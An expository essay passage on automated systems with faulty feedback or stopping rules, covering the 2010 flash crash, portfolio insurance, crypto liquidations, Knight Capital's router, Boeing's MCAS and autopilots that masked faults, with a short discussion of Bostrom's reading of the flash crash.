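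Nanex and the regulators disagree less about timing than they appear to. According to the staff report, the program sold about 35,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45. That leaves about 40,000, more than half the total, for the six minutes after the low. The program's average pace rose from roughly 2,700 contracts a minute to 6,700, whereas the company's earlier sale had averaged at most 250. The program's fastest selling therefore came too late to have caused the fall.

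The claim about liquidity has weaker support. Menkveld and Yueshen found that in the same sale, half of the program's orders were limit orders, which set a minimum price, and half were market orders, which accept whatever price is available. Kirilenko and colleagues cite this result against Nanex. Themis Trading, a brokerage critical of high-frequency trading, says that the data came from Nanex and the seller, so different records are unlikely to explain the disagreement.

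The high-frequency traders' part in the crash is easier to establish, because Kirilenko and colleagues had records that identified the account on each side of every E-mini trade. They examined more than 15,000 accounts over four days and classed the 16 most active intermediaries as high-frequency traders. The usual relationship between these traders' holdings and the price did not change during the crash. Their combined holdings never went much above 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, but in the minutes before the low, long-term sellers were trying to sell about 30,000 more contracts than long-term buyers wanted. The high-frequency traders' normal pattern could not absorb that imbalance, and their sale of 2,000 contracts coincided with a further sharp fall. These statistics can't show whether the sale caused the fall or the fall caused the sale. A slower group of market makers kept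 what it had bought until after the halt, but it never held more than 1,500 contracts.

Most of the imbalance went to other traders, many of whom were probably buying futures and selling shares to profit from the difference in price. This arbitrage normally lets a seller in one market reach buyers in another. In *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, Menkveld and Yueshen (2019) offer what they call suggestive evidence that arbitrage broke down, leaving the seller to rely on buyers in a single market. They show that this can be extremely costly. If they are right, total volume was a doubly poor guide, since no one could tell from it that the seller had lost access to buyers in other markets.

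In 2015, US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in west London, with manipulating the E-mini market and contributing to the crash. They accused him of spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. According to the US authorities, Sarao's program maintained sell orders worth as much as $200 million on the day of the crash and switched off at about 2:40 p.m., just before the steepest fall. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, but his plea did not settle how much his orders contributed to the crash.

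The economist Eric Aldrich, the law professor Joseph Grundfest and the astrophysicist Gregory Laughlin doubted that they had much. WatersTechnology's *(Still) Deconstructing the Flash Crash* reports their conclusion that the unsettled market and the size and execution of the Waddell & Reed sale were together enough to explain the crash. That is close to the regulators' original account.

Parts of the feedback account look solid. Nanex and the regulators agree that firms resold contracts among themselves at great speed. Volume was high when buy orders had almost disappeared, and the program sold faster, as a volume rule would require. The evidence is weakest for the claim that the program's own sales caused the extra volume. Nobody has measured *h*, and other investors' sales must have set off reselling too. Long-term sellers sold more than 80,000 contracts net before the halt, and the program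 accounted for less than half of them. The program probably made the fall worse, and the volume it generated may have made it sell faster, but the evidence doesn't show an explosive loop centred on the program.

### Pauses that removed the buyers

The second crisis began at about 2:45, just before the futures market started to recover. Many firms that normally bought and sold individual stocks had set their trading systems to pause automatically if prices moved too far, so that people could check whether it was safe to continue. On 6 May the same sudden fall triggered many of these pauses at once.

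The people in charge then had good reasons to hesitate. The prices might be errors, or the exchanges might cancel some trades and leave a firm with only one side of a transaction. Some feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. Many firms offered to trade less or at worse prices, and a significant number withdrew completely. Others went back to trading by hand but had to limit themselves to a few stocks, because they couldn't keep up with a nearly tenfold rise in volume.

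Sell orders kept arriving. Some were stop-loss orders, which sell automatically if a stock falls to a given price, so each fall could trigger more of them. Meanwhile, brokers that usually filled small investors' orders themselves began sending them to the exchanges. Market makers who had withdrawn still had a duty to quote prices, and they met it with stub quotes, which were so far from the market price that nobody was supposed to accept them. A stub quote could now be the only one available to an order to sell at any price. Some shares traded for a cent and others for $100,000.

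More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 levels. The exchanges later cancelled the trades beyond that limit. But more than 98 percent of the shares traded in those 20 minutes changed hands within 10 percent of their 2:40 price.

The New York Stock Exchange had its own safeguard, which slowed trading in a stock after a sharp move. CME Group, the owner of the Chicago exchange, notes that the safeguard took effect for Procter & Gamble at 2:45:52 and for the consulting firm Accenture at 2:46:10, when the E-mini was already recovering. Orders moved to other trading venues, which may have had fewer buyers, and both stocks kept falling. Procter & Gamble fell from $60 to $39.37 in about three and a half minutes, according to Lehalle.

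The exchange's five-second halt in the E-mini stopped buyers and sellers together, and new buy orders could build up before trading resumed. When a single market maker pauses, its bids disappear while everyone else's sell orders keep coming. The pause is harmless if other firms keep bidding. If ten firms each paused 1 percent of the time for unrelated reasons, all ten would almost never be absent together, but a shared trigger can make them all pause in the same second, just as an overload can make every retry fail. Regulators soon introduced pauses that stop trading in a stock on every US exchange at once.

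A thin market can also crash without any feedback. Golub and colleagues examined 5,140 very small flash crashes, in which a stock moved more than 0.8 percent, up or down, within a second and a half. The crashes lasted about 0.4 seconds on average. The researchers attributed about 68 percent of them to a type of order that trades through the available offers on one exchange without searching for better prices elsewhere. One such order can produce a price chart that looks like a runaway, so the shape of the chart is poor evidence of a feedback loop.

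### Bostrom's reading

The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the flash crash as an early lesson about automation in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book on the risks of advanced AI. In his reading, competent people gave a program an instruction based on the sensible assumption that volume is a good measure of liquidity. The assumption failed in a situation they had not foreseen, and the program kept following the instruction exactly. Unlike Knight Capital's faulty trading software in 2012, the program was doing what its users had set it up to do.

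Bostrom follows the official account closely, so he repeats its uncertain parts. He says the program worsened the downward spiral because it treated the fast traders' volume as liquidity, but this fits poorly with the finding that the program sold mostly after the low. His point that the program wrongly assumed high volume meant high liquidity holds up better. Volume was high while buy orders were vanishing, and a program that measured only volume could not distinguish this market from a healthy one.

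He also gives automation some credit. The exchange's halt was automatic because its designers correctly expected that events might move too fast for people to respond. The halt worked using only a preset limit on the price move, without any judgement about what the sellers were trying to do.

### Portfolio insurance in October 1987

A program that tracks the price can still make a crash worse. Portfolio insurance, a strategy that many US pension funds used in the 1980s, aimed to keep the value of a fund's shares above a set minimum. The fund followed a formula, selling stock index futures or shares as prices fell, to reduce its losses from any further fall, and buying back in as prices rose. This could work well for a single fund in a large market, because its own sales hardly moved the price.

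The Brady Report (1988), from a presidential inquiry, estimated that the strategy covered $60 billion to $90 billion of shares by October 1987. A typical formula required selling about 20 percent of a portfolio after a 10 percent fall in the market. With $60 billion insured, every 1 percent fall would require sales of about $1.2 billion.

The outcome depends on how far those sales move the price. If $1.2 billion of selling lowers the market by another 0.5 percent, the funds sell $0.6 billion in the next round, and the market eventually falls 2 percent in total. At that rate, an initial fall of any size doubles. If the same selling lowers the market by 1 percent or more, the rounds do not shrink, and selling ends only when the funds run out of shares or stop following the formula. These price effects are assumed for illustration. In practice, the effect grows as buyers become scarce.

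The market fell about 10 percent between Wednesday 14 October and Friday 16 October. The formulas called for at least $12 billion of sales, but the Brady Report estimated that the funds had sold less than $4 billion by Friday's close. They therefore began Monday with a large backlog of sales, which other investors could anticipate. On Monday 19 October the funds sold futures equivalent to about $4 billion of shares, more than 40 percent of futures volume excluding trades by the exchange floor's own traders. Three of them also sold almost $2 billion of shares directly. The Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 508 points, or 22.6 percent, still its largest one-day percentage fall.

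The economist Richard Roll objected in *The International Crash of October 1987* (1988) that portfolio insurance could not be the basic cause of the crash. Of the 23 national markets he compared, 19 fell by more than 20 percent that month, and the US decline was among the smallest in local currency. Most of the other countries had little or no portfolio insurance. This is strong evidence that something else started the worldwide fall. It is weaker evidence about the pace of selling in New York and Chicago on the Monday, when a handful of funds accounted for much of the trading.

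The funds' formulas responded to falling prices by selling, which was the wrong response for the market as a whole. The Waddell & Reed program would have needed to do the opposite and slow its selling as the price fell.

### Forced sales in crypto markets

A fund using portfolio insurance could disobey its formula, but investors who trade with borrowed money often have no such choice. Their lenders require them to keep enough collateral, and if they fall short, they must add money or sell. *Understanding Flash Crash Contagion and Systemic Risk* (Paulin, Calinescu and Wooldridge, 2018) describes the resulting margin spiral, in which losses force a sale, the sale lowers the price, and the lower price causes new losses. Other investors who own the same asset also lose money and may have to sell in turn.

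Borrowing makes a fund sell far more after a small fall in prices. Suppose a fund has $100 of assets, of which $10 is its own money, and may not hold assets worth more than ten times its own money. A 5 percent fall leaves it with $95 of assets, of which $5 is its own money. It may now hold only $50 of assets, so it must sell $45, nearly half of what it has left. An insured pension fund would have sold about a tenth of its shares after the same fall.

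Cryptocurrency exchanges automate this process. A trader can put up $1,000 and take a $10,000 position in bitcoin, and a price drop of just under 10 percent uses up almost all of the collateral. The exchange's software then liquidates the position, closing it without asking the trader. The software's goal is to close the position while the collateral still covers the loss, but its sales can lower the price enough to trigger the liquidation of other traders' positions.

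On 10 October 2025 President Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff on Chinese goods. Bitcoin fell from about $122,000 earlier in the day to below $105,000, and many smaller cryptocurrencies lost more than half their value before partly recovering. The data firm CoinGlass counted more than $19 billion of liquidated positions in 24 hours, the largest such total on record, belonging to about 1.6 million traders. About $16.7 billion of these positions were bets that prices would rise, and closing them meant selling into a falling market.

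The $19 billion is the total size of the liquidated positions. Most of that money was borrowed, so the traders' own losses were smaller. The tariff news would have lowered prices even without the liquidations, so the total doesn't measure how much of the fall they caused. CoinGlass thought the true total was probably higher because some exchanges report only part of their liquidations.

When some exchanges ran short of buyers for the positions they were closing, they used a last resort called auto-deleveraging, which closes profitable positions on the other side of the market to cancel out the losing ones. This avoids another sale at an even lower price. But a trader who held the profitable position as protection against losses elsewhere suddenly loses that protection and may have to sell something else.

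Switching off liquidation during a crash could also cause losses. If the price keeps falling, a position can end up worth less than the loan behind it, and the exchange or its other customers must cover the difference. It is easier to intervene earlier, when traders borrow. If their positions were worth twice their own money instead of ten times, they could survive a fall of nearly 50 percent. Paulin and colleagues simulated funds that used borrowed money to hold the same assets, and their results suggest that precautions taken before a crash may work better than reactions once it is spreading.

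## When the signal to stop is missing or false: Knight Capital and the Boeing 737 MAX

The Waddell & Reed program did have one stopping rule that worked: it finished when it had sold its 75,000 contracts. Filling an order is a finite task, but it ends only if the program keeps an accurate count. The success test for such a task is a subtraction:

remaining = quantity ordered − quantity counted as filled

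Suppose a program has to buy 1,000 shares and buys 100 at a time. After ten purchases, its count of shares bought reaches 1,000 and it stops. If the count stays at zero even though every purchase succeeds, the measured error stays at 1,000 shares and the program keeps buying.

A false measurement can do the same damage as a missing one. If a thermostat is set to 20°C but its sensor sticks at 18°C, the furnace keeps running after the room passes 20°C.

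### How Knight Capital's router lost count

Knight Capital, a stockbroker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million on the morning of 1 August 2012 because a count in its software got stuck. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) traces the failure to software that Knight had stopped using nine years earlier.

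Knight's order router, SMARS, split customers' orders, known as parent orders, into smaller child orders and sent these to exchanges. An old function in the router, Power Peg, counted the shares traded for each parent order and stopped sending child orders once the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the router's servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counting step to an earlier point in the code so that another application could use it. This left Power Peg without a working count, and Knight didn't retest the function.

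In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a new New York Stock Exchange program for small investors' orders. Its programmers wrote code to replace Power Peg and switched it on with Power Peg's old flag, a yes-or-no marker attached to an order. From 27 July, Knight copied the new code to the router's eight servers in stages, but a technician missed one of them. Knight did not require a second person to check the work, and nobody noticed. The flag now activated the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

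When the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server began sending child orders in rapid succession, regardless of how many shares it had already traded. Over about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades, an average of almost 19,000 per order. The trades involved 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others.

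The booksellers' programs on Amazon raised their prices by a larger amount each day. Knight's router caused losses without escalating, by repeating the same small purchase or sale thousands of times. Another part of Knight's order system correctly recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but it could not pass this information to the router.

### Warnings and limits that could not stop the router

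Knight had a chance to find the fault before the market opened. From about 8:01 a.m., flagged orders for early trading caused an internal system to send emails that mentioned SMARS and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Power Peg was a function that the new code was supposed to have replaced. A group of employees received 97 of these emails before 9:30, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and employees generally did not read them as they arrived.

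Knight's technicians tried to diagnose the problem while the router was still trading and losing money. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. The fault was on the one server that had missed the update, so undoing the change, often a sensible first response to a software failure, spread the problem. Power Peg was still present on the other seven servers, and flagged orders now activated it there too. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

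The SEC already had a rule intended to contain such errors. In November 2010 it adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, for brokers that send orders directly to exchanges. All of the rule's requirements had been in effect for eight months when Knight's router failed. The rule requires controls to block orders that would take a customer or the firm past a preset credit or capital limit. The controls must also reject orders that exceed reasonable limits on price or size, individually or over a short period, and orders that appear to be duplicates. Each year the broker must review how well its controls work, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

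Knight had several controls at earlier stages of its order system, but few at the point where SMARS sent orders to the market. It did not compare the orders leaving the router with those that entered it. One control limited order prices, but it did not apply to orders received before the market opened and intended for the opening auction, including the 212 orders.

Knight also had no firm-wide capital limit that could block orders. The unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a $2 million position limit, but no automatic control enforced it. The final positions totalled $6.65 billion, so at the average pace the account would have passed its limit in less than a second. Senior employees saw the position growing when the market opened, but they could not quickly find the source because the account also collected trades from elsewhere. Their main monitoring tool did not display the limits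 or send alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

Knight had also missed an earlier warning. In October 2011, one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to generate real price quotes, which cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system without asking whether others could send mistaken orders. It later agreed to pay a $12 million penalty for the 2012 failure, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) said the case was its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

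### How MCAS could act again and again

Knight's router never received the signal that its work was done, while an automatic system on the Boeing 737 MAX received a false signal that it needed to act.

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing mounted them higher and farther forward. The angle at which an aircraft's wings meet the oncoming air is called the angle of attack. When it is high, the MAX's engines make the control column feel lighter than US regulations allow. To correct this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. It tilts the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down, so the pilot has to pull harder on the column.

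The US Federal Aviation Administration describes the original design of MCAS in *Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX* (FAA (2020)). MCAS operated only with the autopilot off and the wing flaps retracted. It activated when a single sensor measured an angle of attack above a threshold. One command could tilt the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, which took about nine seconds. Once the angle of attack had fallen far enough, MCAS moved the stabiliser back and stopped.

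Pilots could interrupt a command with the electric trim switches on their control wheels, which moved the same stabiliser. But when a pilot released the switch, MCAS reset. If the sensor still showed a high angle five seconds later, MCAS issued another nose-down command, however far the stabiliser had already moved. Without the pilot's corrections, a constant false reading would have led to only one command.

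### Lion Air 610

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the sea shortly after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, found that the left angle-of-attack sensor read about 21 degrees higher than the right one. A repair shop had miscalibrated the left sensor before mechanics installed it the day before the crash.

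The crew of the previous flight had faced the same fault and landed safely. An off-duty pilot travelling in the cockpit told them that the aircraft was diving. The captain then shut off the stabiliser's electric motor with two cutout switches. He turned the motor back on once, but the nose dropped again, so he switched it off and the crew adjusted the stabiliser by hand for the rest of the flight. His written report listed several instrument warnings but did not mention the cutout switches. The FAA concluded from this flight that an average crew with no prior knowledge could deal with the fault, but one success was weak evidence for that, especially with an extra pilot in the cockpit.

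On the accident flight, automatic trim first pushed the nose down for about ten seconds when the crew retracted the flaps, two minutes after take-off. The captain then called for the flaps again, and MCAS could not operate until the crew retracted them. KNKT's timeline shows 26 MCAS activations in the remaining six and a half minutes. The captain was flying during the first 21 and the first officer during the last five.

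| | First 21 activations | Last 5 activations |
|---|---|---|
| Nose-down movement by MCAS | About 96 seconds | About 24 seconds |
| Nose-up movement by the pilots | About 120 seconds | About 10 seconds |
| Stabiliser position (lower is more nose-down) | Mostly around 5 to 6 units | Fell from 5.4 to 0.3 units |

The captain kept the aircraft under control by undoing each command almost completely. The first officer's corrections were too short, and each new command started from a worse position than the last. He eventually pulled on the control column with 103 pounds of force, but the aircraft continued to descend.

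The faulty left sensor still responded to the aircraft's movements, but it read 21 degrees above the true angle. At one point it read 18 degrees while the right sensor read minus 3. The nose would have had to drop much too far before the left sensor gave a normal reading.

The pilots received several warnings that did not identify the cause. The left control column shook for most of the flight, as it does to warn of a stall, and the instruments showed conflicting speeds and altitudes. The first officer spent much of the flight searching for and reading a checklist for unreliable airspeed. Boeing had intended every MAX to display an alert when its two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but a software error had disabled the alert on aircraft without an optional gauge, including this one. Neither the flight manual nor the crew's training covered MCAS.

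### Ethiopian Airlines 302

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) describes four MCAS activations. Shortly after take-off the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, while the right sensor showed about 15.

MCAS first activated when the crew retracted the flaps, and it ran for nine seconds. The captain moved the stabiliser back for about two seconds, not nearly long enough to undo the command. Five seconds after he stopped, MCAS activated again. He interrupted it with nine seconds of nose-up trim, and the crew then used the cutout switches. A third command followed five seconds after his last correction, but the stabiliser did not move.

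The cutout switches had stopped MCAS, but they had also disabled the pilots' electric trim. The stabiliser was still in a nose-down position, and the first officer reported that trimming by hand was not working. High speed makes hand trimming harder, and with the engines still near take-off power, the aircraft was approaching its maximum permitted speed, which it soon exceeded. For two and a half minutes the crew held the nose up by pulling on the control columns with an average force of 94 pounds.

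They then turned the electric motor back on, apparently to use their trim switches, and made two brief nose-up corrections. Five seconds after the second, MCAS activated for the fourth time. The nose dropped steeply within seconds, and the flight recordings ended 23 seconds after the activation began.

The Ethiopian investigators blamed the crash solely on Boeing, and French and US investigators objected (AviationPros, *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error*, 2023). The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) argued that the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures (Aviation Week, *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*). The NTSB also noted that Boeing had sent airlines information about MCAS four months before the crash. The crew's use of the cutout switches suggests that some of this information had reached them.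 But to recover, they also had to control their speed and return the stabiliser to a safe position while dealing with several misleading warnings.

The NTSB thought a bird had probably broken the sensor's vane, while the Ethiopian report highlighted earlier electrical faults on the aircraft. Whichever is right, one bad reading should not have been enough to keep MCAS going.

### A pilot's corrections as evidence

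The MCAS software already detected each use of the trim switches, so Boeing could have designed it to treat repeated corrections by the pilots as a sign that something was wrong, without adding a sensor. Instead, Boeing chose to have the system reset after a correction.

There was a reason for MCAS to give little weight to a single act of opposition from the pilot. Pulling back on the column normally stops automatic nose-down trim on a 737, but MCAS had to bypass this safeguard because its purpose was to make the column heavier while the pilot was pulling. A pilot close to a stall can also be mistaken.

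Repeated corrections are much stronger evidence of a false activation than a single correction. Suppose, for illustration, that one activation in 10,000 is false, and that pilots trim against 80 percent of false activations but only 20 percent of correct ones. Each correction then multiplies the odds of a false activation by four. After one correction, the odds are about 1 in 2,500. After seven, the activation is more likely to be false than correct, and after ten the odds are over 100 to 1. In practice the odds would rise more slowly, because one mistaken pilot can repeat the same error. But the captain of Lion Air 610 opposed 21 activations in just over five minutes. After the first few, the software could have checked the other sensor, or suspended MCAS and warned the crew.

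A congressional committee's *Preliminary Investigative Findings* (2020) concluded that Boeing had assumed pilots could deal with any MCAS malfunction, although most did not know that the system existed. Boeing had not tested this assumption realistically. Ethiopian investigators, quoted in AVweb's *Boeing Faulted, Not the Pilots*, found that its hazard tests had not simulated a false high reading or the other warnings it would set off. Boeing's safety assessment therefore relied on pilots to correct MCAS, even though the software responded to each correction by preparing to act again.

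### The redesign as a stopping rule

The FAA approved a redesigned MCAS in November 2020. Three changes in the software work together as a stopping rule.

The first is a comparison of the two angle-of-attack sensors. If their readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees for longer than a set time, the software turns off MCAS for the rest of the flight and a warning light comes on. The readings differed by 21 and 59 degrees on the two accident flights, far above this limit. With only two sensors, the software can detect a disagreement but can't determine which reading is correct, so it stops using both.

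A single bad sensor now disables a system that otherwise works, along with Speed Trim, a related function that helps pilots feel when the aircraft has departed from its set speed. The FAA tested the aircraft's behaviour in a stall without either system and found it acceptable, which makes the loss easier to justify. The 5.5-degree limit is also a compromise. Air flows differently past the two sides of the aircraft, so a much lower limit would cause false stops, but errors smaller than 5.5 degrees can still go undetected.

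After the Lion Air report came out, Boeing announced that MCAS would turn on only if both sensors agreed. The design that the FAA approved makes an exception when the aircraft detects an electrical failure in one sensor. MCAS then continues to operate using the other. This keeps MCAS and Speed Trim available but removes the cross-check. The FAA considered a second, independent failure on the same flight extremely improbable.

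The second change allows MCAS to act only once each time the angle of attack becomes high. The measured angle must fall well below the threshold before MCAS can activate again. Using the trim switches now pauses a command without resetting it. If a pilot interrupts a 2.5-degree command after one degree, MCAS can later add at most 1.5 degrees. MCAS also activates only if the angle rises past the threshold after the flaps are up, so a sensor stuck at a high reading since take-off, as on the Ethiopian flight, would not trigger it. However, MCAS may provide less help during a long manoeuvre when the angle really is high, because it can't issue a second full command after the pilot trims against the first.

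A reading that swung above and below the threshold could still trigger repeated commands, so the third change limits their combined effect. The software compares the stabiliser's position with its position when MCAS first activated. If the difference reaches a set limit, MCAS and Speed Trim turn off for the rest of the flight. Boeing set the limit so that pilots can always keep the aircraft level with the control column alone. A series of real manoeuvres could in principle reach the limit and disable MCAS when it was working properly, although the FAA does not expect the limit to be reached.

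The new software still doesn't treat a pilot's corrections as evidence of a fault. It pauses while the pilot trims and may then resume, even if the pilot has opposed it several times. This matters much less now that MCAS can't command more trim than the pilot can counter. The FAA also required that safety after a stabiliser failure not depend on how quickly the crew carried out an emergency procedure, so Boeing made the aircraft's two flight control computers check each other's trim commands. If they disagree, one computer can shut off the other's commands.

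### Missing signals and false ones

Correct information was available in all three cases. Knight's order system had recorded the completed trades, and the right-hand sensor on each aircraft was working. The automatic systems kept going because their stopping conditions didn't use that information.

The missing signal at Knight would have been easier to detect than the false one on the 737 MAX. The firm could have compared the orders entering the router with those leaving it, and the mismatch would soon have been enormous. A false signal can look normal by itself. The FAA notes that a miscalibrated sensor like Lion Air's can send wrong values that the aircraft's computers label as valid. The software needs a second measurement to expose the error, and even that fails if both sensors are wrong in the same way.

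A limit on the total action works whether the stop signal is missing or false, because it does not depend on that signal. A $2 million limit that blocked further orders would have stopped Knight's router almost immediately. It might also have interrupted some legitimate customer orders while Knight looked for the cause, but that would have been much less harmful than losing $460 million. On the MAX, the drawback is a heavier workload for the pilots, who must fly without MCAS and Speed Trim until they land.

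## When a controller hides trouble until it reaches its limit

A controller's measurements can be accurate and still give no sign of a growing fault. Suppose a furnace holds a house at 20°C while the loft insulation slowly rots. The furnace runs for 30 minutes of every hour in November, 45 in December and 60 in January, but the thermometer reads 20°C throughout. Once the furnace runs all the time, it is saturated. Any further loss of heat then makes the house colder, and the trouble seems to the people inside to have only just started.

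People looked only at the error, which the controller removed. The fault showed up only in the controller's effort, the share of its available action it was using.

### How integral action hides a fault

A controller that acts only in proportion to the present error can't hide a fault completely. It needs some error to produce any action, so as the house loses more heat, the temperature settles further below the target. Many controllers remove this leftover error with integral action. They keep a running sum of past error, and the command they send grows with the sum:

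command = integral gain × sum of (error × time)

Even a small error makes the sum grow, so the command rises until the error is gone. Most controllers also respond to the present error, but the examples here leave out that response.

Suppose a fault pushes a measurement off target by one more unit every minute, and each unit of control action cancels one unit of the fault. The actuator (the motor or valve that carries out the command) can deliver at most 10 units. With an integral gain of 10 per minute, an error of 0.1 units raises the command by one unit per minute, just enough to match the fault's growth.

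| Minutes since the fault began | Size of fault | Effort | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 19% | 0.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 49% | 0.1 |
| 9 | 9 | 89% | 0.1 |
| 11 | 11 | 100% | 1 |
| 13 | 13 | 100% | 3 |

Until the actuator reaches its limit, the error depends on how fast the fault is growing, not on its size. An alarm set at an error of 1 would sound after 11 minutes, when the actuator had already been at its limit for almost a minute. An alarm set at 70 percent effort would sound about four minutes earlier.

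### Integrator windup

Integral action also causes trouble after saturation, because the sum can keep growing while the actuator is at its limit. Engineers call this integrator windup. Suppose an error of 2 units lasts 30 seconds and the integral gain is 0.1 per second. This adds 2 × 30 × 0.1 = 6 units to the command. If the actuator starts from zero and can deliver only 1 unit, it reaches its limit after 5 seconds. The remaining 25 seconds add 5 units to the command with no immediate effect.

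When the measurement reaches the target, the command is still 6, so the actuator keeps pushing at full strength and the measurement overshoots. Only an error in the opposite direction reduces the sum. An opposite error of 1 unit takes 50 seconds to cancel the excess, and the actuator pushes the wrong way at full strength during that time.

One standard remedy is to freeze the sum at saturation, leaving out any error that would push the command further past the limit but still counting error in the other direction. In the example, the command stops at 1 and begins to fall as soon as the error reverses. The controller needs either a correct value for the actuator's limit or a signal that the actuator has reached it. If the software is set to a limit of 2 units when the true limit is 1, an excess of 1 unit can still build up, and an opposite error of 1 takes 10 seconds to cancel it.

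The other remedy is to reduce the sum whenever the command exceeds what the actuator delivers, in proportion to the gap between them. If the controller subtracts half the gap every second, the command in the example levels off at 1.4 units, and an opposite error of 1 cancels the excess in just over two seconds. The method still works if the actuator's limit changes, but it requires a measurement or a good model of the actual output. A position sensor that reads half a unit too low would create a false gap, and the controller would settle with an error of 2.5 units.

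Neither remedy strengthens the actuator or alerts anyone that it has reached its limit. But a controller with the information needed for either remedy could also report how hard it is driving the actuator. In two airline accidents, the autopilots gave the pilots no such report.

### China Airlines 006

On 19 February 1985, China Airlines flight 006, a Boeing 747SP with 274 people on board, was flying from Taipei to Los Angeles at 41,000 feet. The NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) reconstructs what happened from the flight data recorder. The autopilot was holding altitude and course and keeping the wings almost level, while a linked system adjusted the engines to hold speed.

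At about 10:11 a.m. Pacific time, the outer engine on the right wing failed to speed up with the other three, and about 90 seconds later it flamed out. The uneven thrust pulled the aircraft to the right. Pilots are trained to counter this mainly with the rudder, but the autopilot could use only the ailerons and spoilers, the surfaces on the wings that control roll. It turned the control wheel to the left, then further left as the aircraft slowed.

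| Time | Control wheel | Bank |
|---|---|---|
| 10:12:30 | 7° left | 2° left |
| 10:13:10 | 20° left | 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left, the autopilot's limit | About 3° left |
| 10:13:58 | At the limit | Level |
| 10:14:33 | About 22° left | 23° right |
| 10:14:50 | 20° left | 64° right |

For a minute after the flameout, the attitude indicator, which shows pitch and bank, looked almost normal, and the heading hardly changed. The crew could see the airspeed falling. The only other sign of worsening control was the position of the wheel, but the captain wasn't holding it, and it wasn't part of his instrument scan. In its training manual, Boeing told pilots to trim the rudder after an engine failure until the wheel was roughly centred, in effect using the wheel to gauge how much correction was being applied.

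The captain disconnected the autopilot 67 seconds after it reached its limit, so that he could lower the nose and regain speed. By then the aircraft was banked 64 degrees. It rolled all the way over, pitched almost 70 degrees nose-down and fell more than 10,000 feet in 33 seconds. The pilots became disoriented in cloud and thought their attitude indicators had failed. The captain regained control at about 9,500 feet, after the aircraft emerged from the cloud, and landed at San Francisco. Two people were seriously injured, and the aircraft had lost large pieces of its tail.

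The autopilot's correction had also been worsening the loss of speed. Keeping the left wing low made the aircraft slip sideways, which added drag. At lower speeds, the autopilot had to move the controls even further. Rudder trim could balance a failed outer engine even with the other three at maximum continuous thrust, but the autopilot couldn't use the rudder.

The NTSB concluded that the autopilot "effectively masked" the approaching loss of control. It gave the probable cause as the captain's preoccupation with the engine and failure to monitor the instruments, and listed over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. Masking explains why the captain had so little early warning, but it doesn't explain the last 50 seconds, when the attitude indicator showed a growing right bank while he concentrated on the airspeed.

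### Comair 3272

On 9 January 1997, Comair flight 3272, a twin-engine turboprop carrying 29 people, was approaching Detroit in cloud. According to the NTSB's *In-Flight Icing Encounter and Uncontrolled Collision with Terrain* (1998), a thin, rough layer of ice had formed on its wings. The autopilot was holding the aircraft at 4,000 feet and turning it left, but it did not control engine power. As the aircraft slowed, the autopilot raised the nose to hold the altitude, which brought the wings closer to a stall.

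At 3:54:10 p.m., the left bank was steepening faster than the turn required, and the autopilot began turning the control wheel to the right to resist it. The autopilot normally commanded a bank of no more than about 25 degrees and would disconnect at 45, but the crew had no warning between those angles.

The visible signs were faint at first. Until about eight seconds before the autopilot disconnected, the wheel moved no more than 10 degrees and the bank did not exceed 30 degrees. The pilots could have noticed that the wheel was turning right during a left turn, but they were adding power to hold their speed. About three seconds before the disconnection, the captain pointed out the low-speed indication to the first officer.

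The autopilot disconnected 14 seconds after it began resisting the roll, releasing its whole correction at once. In less than two seconds, the wheel swung from 18 degrees right to 19 degrees left and the bank increased from 45 degrees to about 140, nearly upside down. The pilots reacted within a second but could not recover. The cockpit recording ended 16 seconds after the disconnection, and everyone on board died.

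Simulator tests indicated that the pilots could have kept control by reducing the angle of attack at almost any time before the autopilot disconnected. The NTSB concluded that if they had been flying by hand, they would probably have felt the growing force on the wheel and acted. In a later incident involving the same type of aircraft, the pilots of Westair flight 7233 felt a shudder in icing conditions and disconnected the autopilot themselves. The aircraft rolled back and forth several times and dropped 600 feet below its assigned altitude, but they recovered. They had also switched on the wing de-icing, so the comparison doesn't show how much flying by hand helped.

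Masking only partly explains the Comair crash. The NTSB mainly blamed the FAA's inadequate standards and procedures for flight in ice. It said the crew contributed by deciding to fly slowly in icing conditions with the flaps retracted.

### Reporting effort as well as error

A controller that can hide a fault should display its effort alongside the error and give a warning when that effort reaches a set share of its authority, the most action it can command. On the China Airlines flight, a warning set at 70 percent of the autopilot's authority would have come at about 16 degrees of wheel. The wheel passed that point at around 10:13:00, when the aircraft was banked only 3 degrees. That was about 40 seconds before the autopilot reached its limit and nearly two minutes before the captain disconnected it.

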